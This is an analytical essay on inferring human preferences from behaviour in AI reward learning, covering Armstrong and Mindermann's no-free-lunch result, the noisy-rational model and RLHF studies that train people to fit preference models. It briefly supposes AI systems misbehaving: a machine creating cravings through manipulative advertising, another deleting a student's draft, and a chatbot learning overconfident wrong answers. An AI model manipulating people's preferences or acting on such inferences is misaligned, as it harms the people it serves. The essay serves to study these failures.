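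A simplicity prior typically halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit. If the sensible pair is 1,000 bits longer than a degenerate one, an observer who relies on simplicity will effectively never choose the sensible pair. But if the sensible pair is the simplest of all, and building a degenerate pair from it takes another 20 bits, the degenerate pair is about a million times less probable. The proved results allow gaps of up to c bits, so pairs of "comparable complexity" can have very different probabilities. So for the degenerate pairs, the case against Occam's razor depends heavily on the conjecture.

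The negated pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. Negating a pair twice gives back the original, so the proof can't show which of the two is shorter. One programmer may describe a person as maximising a reward, and another may describe the same person as minimising a cost. Their programs will be almost equally long, but their numbers will have opposite signs. We therefore can't tell from a program's length whether a high number means that something is good for the person.

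The choice of language for measuring complexity also matters. Switching languages changes complexities by at most a fixed constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that somebody could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the single character 0 and every other pair is extremely long. Lattimore and Hutter expect such quirks to disappear in larger classification problems if the language is natural. Observing more behaviour can't remove them here, because it never favours one compatible pair over another. A designer who chose a language that makes sensible pairs short would be building a view of rationality into it.

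A similar trick works on physics, which may make the argument seem to prove too much. Someone could describe the history of the universe with empty initial conditions and a single "law" that lists everything that happens. That description is useless for working out what would have happened if things had been different, and physicists can test rival answers by setting up new experiments. An experiment can also show what a person would do in new circumstances, but the policy π already includes that, so the experiment can't show which part of the person's behavior is a mistake.

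### Statements, reaction times and brains

Speaking is an action, so what people say about their wants is part of π. If somebody watching television says they should be out running, a planner that always outputs π produces that remark too, whatever the reward function is. To treat the remark as evidence that television isn't what they want most, an observer has to assume that people know what they want and usually report it honestly. That assumption is often reasonable, although some people say they should be running because it sounds good.

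Reaction times have a similar limitation. If people decide faster when one option is much better, a quick choice of A suggests a large gap in value, which could help separate strong preferences from careless choices. But the speed doesn't show which option is better, because an overwhelming urge to take A could also produce a quick choice even if B would be better.

The theorem is about behaviour, so it doesn't cover knowledge of the brain. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such knowledge could help, and give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards would beat, but Bob is betting as though he has that pair. Alice calls his bet. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he will. Her call is consistent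 with both reward functions, even though they are opposites.

If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but only if the observer knew that the variable labelled "probability of winning" really represents that probability. Brains have no such labels. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it would not without a function that maps brain states to beliefs, preferences and biases.

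Even a complete and correctly labelled program sometimes doesn't settle what an agent prefers. Armstrong's informal version describes a machine that starts by pressing one button, then switches between that button and a second one each time an observer presses a third button, X. One interpretation is that the machine wants to press the first button and X overrides its wishes, like coercive brain surgery. Another is that it wants to press the second, and X releases it from something like an annoying social obligation. X might also change what the machine wants.

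A commenter replied that if the machine were a human being, biology could settle the matter, because an intervention that reduced someone's evolutionary fitness would probably have damaged them. This brings in new evidence, but it also assumes that what is bad for fitness is bad for the person. People who choose to use contraception presumably don't think so. Armstrong and Mindermann also reject the assumption in their paper, arguing that human goals differ from what evolution selects for.

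### Restricting the planners to plausible ones

Another commenter on Armstrong's version thought a few obvious constraints would be enough. That morning he had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, so any pair on which he wanted to stab himself, or didn't care either way, could be ruled out. Armstrong agreed that any particular bad pair is easy to rule out, since doing so takes at most one bit of information. But he thought a huge number of other bad pairs would remain, many of them simpler than the right one, and that adding enough examples would amount to writing out the right answer by hand. Neither showed how many examples it would take.

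People infer each other's wants all the time, and the person concerned often confirms that they were right, which seems to count against Armstrong's argument. In *Is my result wrong*, he suggests that evolution has given people similar "empathy modules", which draw similar conclusions from the same behaviour, including when people apply them to themselves. On this account, people agree because they share assumptions, so their agreement doesn't show that behaviour alone is enough to infer what someone wants.

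He concludes that people should keep trusting these judgements about one another in ordinary life. He is less confident about machines that could change the world so much that the judgements no longer work. His example of how the assumptions get into a system is a clickbait detector. To build one, programmers collect headlines that people click on even though they don't really want to read the articles. Click records don't show which articles people wanted to read, so the programmers supply that judgement themselves each time they label an example, even if it feels like ordinary debugging.

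A comment on that post compares values to the files on a computer. Someone who simulated every particle in the machine could predict its behaviour without mentioning files, and an argument like Armstrong's would then "prove" that computers have none. A rough definition, such as "files are what appears in the file viewer", is enough to make the word useful. For values, the commenter suggests assuming that what people do serves their values better than most other things they could have done. An extra assumption is still needed, but the comment makes that need look much less alarming.

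Restricting the planners therefore solves the practical problem wherever the restriction is true. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that the restriction has to come from outside the observed behaviour. They call it a normative assumption and say they hope to find a minimal one. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* outlines Armstrong's later attempt to supply one. His method starts from "partial preferences", simple judgements that one thing is better than another within the mental model the person was using at the time. The method then sorts these by level, with preferences about preferences above ordinary ones, and combines them from the top down.

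Knowing what an agent is trying to achieve and how rational it is may not be enough to predict its choices, because the observer may not know what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an AI agent always takes the best action according to its own model of the world. In one of the paper's examples, a medical system has learned exactly how well two treatments work on patients whose blood pressure varies naturally. Doctors then want to use it on patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. The system might believe that the first treatment now succeeds 20% of the time and the second 80%, or it might equally believe that the figures are 80% and 40%. Both beliefs fit everything the observer has seen, so the observer can't tell which treatment the system will choose.

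Giving bad pairs a low probability, instead of excluding them, creates another risk. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a machine that can change what people do, for example through manipulative advertising. If somebody buys the product, they may have acquired a new preference, or the machine may have overridden the old one. Suppose that leaving the person alone is worth 0.5 under either interpretation. The machine could instead give them a craving that is very easy to satisfy, which would be worth 1 if the craving counted as a real preference and 0.499 if it didn't. Even if the machine assigns a probability of just 1% to the craving being a real preference, the expected value is 0.504, so it creates the craving. Because the machine chooses which craving to create, it can search for one that is worth creating even at a small probability.

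### An attempt to learn the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accepted that learning people's biases requires some assumptions and tested how much could be learned with only a few. In their example, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can't tell whether the student misjudged the time or wanted to finish late. An observer who assumes the wrong bias, an excessive focus on the short term, might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A machine acting on that inference could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

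Their first assumption was that a person plans the same way in similar environments. This doesn't rule out the negated pair, so they added one of two further assumptions. In one method, they gave a neural network the person's reward function for some tasks. The network learned the person's planner from those tasks and then used it to infer the rewards in the rest. In the other method, they assumed the person was close to optimal. The network first learned to imitate a perfect planner, and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

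They tested both methods on 12 simulated people moving around randomly generated grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. One planned perfectly, and the others included a short-sighted one, an overconfident one and two who gave in to temptation or planned around it. Half of the 12 were noisy versions of the other half. The first method had the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. The table shows the reward a perfect planner earned using the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. The middle columns are simple averages of the results for individual simulated people.

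| Method | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, perfect planning assumed | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, noisy rationality assumed | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting near optimal | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| The same without the near-optimal start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
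| Exact calculation close to perfect planning | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming either standard model with the same network, but the network only approximated planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation, the score for the perfect planner rose to 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the method that knew some rewards. They conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. The table supports this only for people without noise. For noisy people, the exact calculation did far worse than either learning method, because its assumption of near-perfect planning was badly wrong.

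The fifth row comes close to demonstrating Armstrong and Mindermann's point directly. Without the near-optimal start, the method did not include the assumption that people usually do what is good for them, and the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. It still predicted behaviour well. On new grids with the same rewards and different walls, it predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that started near optimal. The exact calculation, which inferred the best rewards for this person, predicted only 25.7%. High accuracy is difficult because several moves are often equally good. A designer who chose among the methods by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that inferred the worst rewards.

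All of these people were simulated, and most did quite well at their tasks, so the assumption that they were close to optimal was roughly true. Shah and colleagues also doubt that a real person has the same biases in very different tasks.

Researchers can also try to make an assumption truer by changing what people do. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people can be led to express their preferences in ways that better fit the model a learning algorithm assumes. A closer match would make the algorithm's inferences more reliable if people's underlying reward functions stayed the same, but their answers alone can't establish whether those functions changed.

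### What a positive β supplies

The noisy-rational model avoids the whole problem by fixing the planner in advance. In the 73/27 example, the choices determine only that

β × (R(A) − R(B)) = 1.

A is better for the person if β is positive, and B is better if β is negative. The size of β only sets the scale. Allowing negative values as well would produce two equally good fits that lead to opposite advice. Restricting β to positive values is the normative assumption that makes inference possible, though papers normally do it without comment, as if it were a notational convention.

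Armstrong and Mindermann consider noisy rationality too strong an assumption, because it leaves no room for systematic bias, and simplicity too weak. To work out which of two options is better, it is enough to assume that people choose the better one more often. Skalse and Abate's results for the action-value model rely on much the same condition. The full noisy-rational model assumes much more, including the exponential form and, for sequences of choices, a particular way of planning ahead. Even the weaker assumption rules out the many people who, like the person in the third row of the first table, have an impulse towards A although B is better for them.

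## What a failure of the model shows under each reading

A psychologist and an engineer who both use the noisy-rational model can correctly draw different conclusions from the same failure. The table compares what four failures mean for each of them.

| Failure | If the model is a claim about people | If the model is a design assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of IIA | The claim is false wherever a new option changes the ratio between two others | Often avoidable, by changing the menus or correcting for similarity |
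| Systematic bias | The claim is false if researchers know the rewards independently; otherwise the fitted rewards absorb the bias | The system learns to serve the bias |
| Undetermined rewards | No evidence against the claim | Harmless in the same environment, possibly costly in a new one |
| No free lunch | No evidence against the claim, though the fitted rewards may not be what people want | The designer has to assume what counts as an error, and behaviour can't confirm the assumption |

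An engineer can often work around violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If annotators split their votes between two near-copies of a response, the engineer can show them two responses at a time or use a correction such as LESS. But a psychologist who tested the model only on pairs of dissimilar options would be avoiding the cases where it fails.

Systematic bias is usually worse for the engineer. For example, a woman sets her alarm clock for 6:30 every evening but presses snooze on 80% of mornings. A psychologist who fits the model to her mornings with β at 1 infers that her reward for snoozing is 1.39 higher than for getting up, and the model then predicts her mornings very well. Her habit counts against the model only if the psychologist has independent knowledge of what she wants. If an engineer builds the same model into a clock that learns from her, the clock learns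 to ring later and makes her late for work.

The results on undetermined rewards and no free lunch matter to an engineer, whose system has to act on one of the reward functions that fit the observed choices, but they do not test whether people are noisily rational. They would hold even if people were, so saying that nobody ever claimed this does not answer them.

### The design defence

That reply works better against evidence that people don't follow the formula. It assumes that people should judge a design by its results, that the result that matters is that the system acts in line with what people want, and that somebody can check this without relying on the model.

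The first two premises are hard to dispute. Structural engineers treat steel beams as perfectly uniform, which they aren't, and nobody objects as long as the bridge stands. But it can be much harder to see whether a system is doing what people want than whether a bridge is standing, so the defence depends mainly on the third premise.

In a 1953 essay on method in economics, Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts what they want it to explain, whether or not its assumptions are realistic. One of his examples is an expert billiards player. An observer can predict the player's shots very well by assuming that he works out the angles with complicated formulas, even though he only plays as if he did.

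Friedman's argument defends the noisy-rational model against the objection that people don't calculate exponentials when they choose, but it doesn't excuse the model's poor predictions about gambles, because Friedman wanted economists to test predictions. So it supports a modest descriptive reading, in which the model only has to predict people's choices correctly.

Friedman's billiards argument gives engineers less help. A spectator at the billiards table knows that the player wants to pot the ball and can see whether it goes in. Friedman also had a reason to expect his assumption to work, since a player who regularly missed would not be an expert. He argued similarly that firms are unlikely to survive for long if they stray too far from maximising their returns. A robot learning from a champion driver is in much the same position as the spectator. But nobody picks the customers at a lunch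 counter for their skill at getting what they want, and an observer can't see whether they chose well.

### When somebody can check the result

Skalse and Abate distinguish learning to imitate someone from finding out what they want. The design defence works well for imitation, because a developer can train a machine on some of the demonstrations and measure how often it does what the person did in the rest.

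The defence also works for many tasks where people want a machine to achieve a goal. An engineer may be unable to write a reward function for putting a peg into a hole using camera images, but anybody can see whether the peg is in. Reward learning is most useful, and its results easiest to check, when people can recognise success but can't easily define it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that simple models of human error have been good enough in narrow domains, where people can behave almost rationally. He thinks such models can work for driving, but probably not for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies.

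The third premise is harder to meet when the aim is to find out what someone wants. The designer of the alarm clock can check its predictions about the snooze button, and these will be good, but no record exists of how much the owner wanted to get up.

The designer could ask her after a month whether the clock is doing what she wants. Her answer is also behaviour, so the designer still has to assume something about how she answers questions. But the check is useful because an answer she gives over lunch is unlikely to contain the same errors as the 6:30 button presses in the training data.

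Repeating the original procedure is a much weaker check. Suppose annotators tend to prefer confident answers, including wrong ones. A chatbot trained on their comparisons will give more confident answers. If the developers then ask similar annotators to compare it with the previous version, they will probably prefer the new one, whether or not it is more useful.

### Doing better than the person

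Christiano's argument about mistakes shows why the design defence can't treat the model of the person as a mere convenience. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every situation. He calls finding any reasonable approximation to what that person wants the "easy goal inference problem", and he thinks it remains wide open.

The complete table perfectly models the person's behaviour, but a machine that follows it will only do what the person would have done. To do better, the machine has to depart from the table, and its model of the person's mistakes determines where. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair."

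Take a doctor who chooses between two drugs. Nine in ten of her patients have typical symptoms, and she gives them the right drug 70% of the time. The others have unusual symptoms that she tends to misread, and she gives them the right drug only 40% of the time. Overall, she is right for 67% of patients.

A machine that copies her probabilities is also right 67% of the time. A machine that assumes noisy rationality infers that the drug she picks more often for each set of symptoms is the better one, and it always gives that drug. It is right for every typical patient and wrong for every unusual one, so it is right 90% of the time overall. This is much better than the doctor's 67%, but the patients with unusual symptoms would have been better off with her. A machine that correctly models how she misreads those symptoms would treat everyone correctly.

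The noisy-rational model allows a machine to do better than the person, but it turns the person's most frequent mistakes into rules that the machine follows. In the hospital, somebody would eventually notice from the patients' records that the unusual cases were going badly, but there might be no such record if the two options were ways of spending a life's savings.

Christiano is also pessimistic about replacing noisy rationality with something better. He expects a model of how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals to be at least as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour. The usual machine learning methods can't find one either, because they reward accurate predictions, and a model can predict a decision accurately without separating the good part from the bad part. He also suspects progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question was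 badly defined than to answer it.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a machine to improve on human judgement in general, but less serious for more limited improvements. The doctor's hospital needs to know which drug works, and it can find that out without studying the doctor or having a theory of what a perfect human being would do.

### Two models of how people compare clips

When people don't choose as the model predicts, a psychologist has to change the model, but an engineer can also try to change how people answer. Research on changing people's answers uses two models of how people compare short clips of behaviour, such as a van driving across a grid.

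Both models put a score for each clip into the noisy-rational formula. In the more common one, the score is the sum of the rewards during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose using regret instead, which measures how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best ones. If actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, the regret of a clip is

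V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end)),

where V is the most reward the van can still collect from a given position.

Suppose each step costs 1, reaching the goal is worth 50, and the van starts five steps away, so V is 45. In one clip the van drives two steps towards the goal, and in the other, two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. The first clip ends where V is 47 and has a regret of 0, while the second ends where V is 43 and has a regret of 4. With β at 1, the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

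Knox and colleagues ask which model people follow and which one a designer would want them to follow, given how much their answers would reveal. On the second question, they prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine which policies are best. The proof works without the exponential formula, as long as people prefer the clip with lower regret more than half the time and split evenly when the regrets are equal.

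Comparisons based on summed reward don't always determine the best policy. Adding 2 to the reward for every step adds 6 to the total of any three-step clip, so it doesn't affect comparisons between clips of that length. But the van now gets a reward of 1 for each step instead of -1, and it can collect more by driving around forever than by reaching the goal. An observer can rule out this reward function only by including some clips that end early.

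To find out which model people follow, Knox and colleagues taught 50 people the rules of a delivery game and collected 1,812 comparisons. The average negative log probability of their answers was 0.57 under the regret model, 0.62 under summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, which means the observed answer typically had a probability of roughly 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers with any precision.

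Despite this poor fit, both models produced near-optimal driving when they had enough of the human comparisons. That supports the design reading, although the researchers had collected some of the comparisons to help the summed-reward model. Without those, that model's van did worse than one that moved at random.

### Changing people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the same delivery game to test whether they could make people's answers fit a chosen model. In one experiment, they showed people each clip's total reward or its regret. This requires already knowing the reward function, so the experiment served as a proof of concept.

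In another experiment, they trained people to work out one of these quantities and base their answers on it. They also tried this with a second game, about a spaceship, which participants saw only after the training. In a further experiment, they changed only the question. They asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" and asked other participants either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

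The table shows how often a noise-free version of each model matched people's answers, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers had tried to influence towards that model.

| What the researchers changed | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Trained people to use it | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Trained people, then changed the game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
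| Reworded the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the quantity had a large effect for both models, and so did training people to use summed reward. Changing the question had a smaller effect, and only for summed reward. Regret already fitted the control groups better in every experiment, so it had less room to improve. When the researchers changed the game after training people to use regret, participants also found it harder to stay focused, so they may have been tired.

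The first experiment had about 40 people in each group, but the others had only nine or ten. The statistical tests in those smaller experiments treated several hundred answers as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

Rewording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to steer their answers towards a third model, which counts lucky outcomes as well as good decisions. The answers moved significantly closer to the regret model instead.

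### A better fit with worse results

Making people fit the model didn't always help the system learn. In the study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, training people to use summed reward greatly improved that model's accuracy, but the reward functions learned from their answers led to good driving less often than those learned from the control group's answers. This result is an exception to the paper's conclusion that all the training led to better reward functions.

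They attribute the failure to the ambiguity about constants. This time they had picked most of the clips at random, so the data lacked some of the comparisons that the summed-reward model needs. When they added 50 artificial comparisons in which one clip reached the goal early, the model learned good reward functions more often.

The summed-reward model learned good reward functions from people trained to use regret, even though it was the wrong model of their answers. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this kind of mismatch. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, it shows that the learner ends up with the optimal advantage of each action, which is how far the action falls short of the best one available. In the van example, a step towards the goal gets 0 and a step away gets −2. They suggest that this explains the good performance,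 but they haven't tested it.

If outcomes are certain, the advantage equals the original reward plus potential shaping, with each position's value V as its potential. A van that treats the advantage as a reward therefore drives correctly on the same map, but may go wrong if a road closes. Here the wrong model of people gave better results than the right one, because the right one left something undetermined that mattered for driving.

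### Does this spoil the evidence?

One objection to training people is that it changes what researchers are trying to measure. This objection is decisive against using the results to describe people, because participants' following a rule that researchers taught them is not evidence of how untrained people choose.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't use the results that way. They say their methods change only how a person expresses their reward function, not the function itself. The design of their experiments almost guaranteed this, because they assigned the reward function and taught it to the participants. The experiments therefore can't show whether the same training would leave someone's own preferences unchanged.

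The criteria for excluding participants also relied on the assigned rewards. The researchers removed anyone who did badly on a test of the rules, or who ever preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. This excluded 19 of 49 people from the first training experiment and 33 of 60 from the experiment on the wording of the question. In a game with fixed points, preferring to hit the sheep is clearly a mistake. But if a designer is trying to learn what people want, throwing out answers that look wrong decides part of the result in advance.

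After the training, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for the regret rule and 4.2 for the summed-reward rule. So people who learned the summed-reward rule probably gave many answers that differed from their own judgement.

Such answers can still be informative. The researchers asked this group which path had the highest score so far, and someone can answer that accurately without thinking that the path is the better one. Answering accurately is harder when nobody has assigned the scores. A customer asked which of two lunches has the better immediate outcome must judge how good each lunch is, and an impulse towards cake could distort that judgement as it distorts the choice.

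Leaving people alone wouldn't produce neutral evidence either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Lauren Treiman and co-workers, who found that people often change their answers when they believe they are training a machine. Since any question influences the answers to some extent, it seems reasonable for designers to word it carefully. If they know what rule people are following, they also know part of the planner, which they could never have learned from behaviour alone.

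The objection is therefore stronger against some methods than others. Asking a clearer question is unlikely to change what people care about, but long training in what to pay attention to might, especially if they started without firm views.

Researchers could partly check for this by training separate groups to follow different rules, inferring a reward function from each group with the matching model, and comparing the results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting data under several models because each provides different information. Preferences based on summed reward show that winning a lottery is better than losing, while those based on regret show that buying the ticket was a bad decision. If the inferred rewards differed by more than the known ambiguities allow, either the training had changed people's preferences or at least one model still fitted badly. Agreement would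 be reassuring, but it couldn't rule out an error that all the groups shared.

### Changing the model to fit people

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, recommend the opposite approach. They argue that systems that learn from human feedback need more realistic models of people, and that no universal model will suffice. A model should be personal, because an expert may give near-perfect demonstrations while a novice can only judge the finished result. It should account for context, because a doctor may evaluate a machine's advice more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. And it should be dynamic, because people learn, get tired and lose interest.

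Lindner and El-Assady acknowledge that researchers use simple models mainly because they make learning tractable, and that more realistic ones will probably make it harder. They also think no single discipline currently offers knowledge at the right level of detail. Neuroscience is too detailed for engineers to use, and the questions psychologists ask are often too broad.

A personal model uses up data quickly. Suppose an annotator has a β of 1 and makes 50 comparisons in which one option is better by exactly 1. Even if the designer knows this gap, which they usually don't, the 95% range for the annotator's β is about 0.4 to 1.6. If β also depends on whether the annotator is fresh or tired, with 25 comparisons in each state, each range widens to about 0.1 to 1.9.

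Realism can also make the rewards less certain. If a customer picks cake over salad 73% of the time, a designer who allows for an impulse of unknown size learns only that

value of cake + impulse − value of salad = 1,

which is compatible with any preference between the two. This designer avoids a confident mistake but has no answer.

Suppose a customer picks salad 73% of the time when ordering in the morning, but cake 73% of the time when ordering at lunch. In a logit model with a rationality parameter of 1, the utility difference shifts by about 2 towards cake. If the designer treats the morning choice as the true preference, the shift is an impulse and salad is better by 1. If the designer thinks that people order salad in the morning to feel virtuous and are more honest when hungry, cake is better by 1. A model that includes the time of ordering predicts both choices equally well under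 either assumption.

Designers can benefit from a more realistic model of people without building it into the system. Lindner and El-Assady hope that better models will let researchers test learning algorithms on simulated people instead of running a new user study for every small change. A designer could keep the noisy-rational model in the system and use a more realistic one to generate the test data. The designer would then know the simulated people's true rewards and could measure directly how well the system served them.

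The value of such a test depends on how closely the simulated people resemble real ones. The B-Pref benchmark simulates annotators who make mistakes, skip some comparisons and give too much weight to what they saw last. Lindner and El-Assady consider it a promising step, but point out that its developers based none of these faults on research into cognitive biases or on human data.
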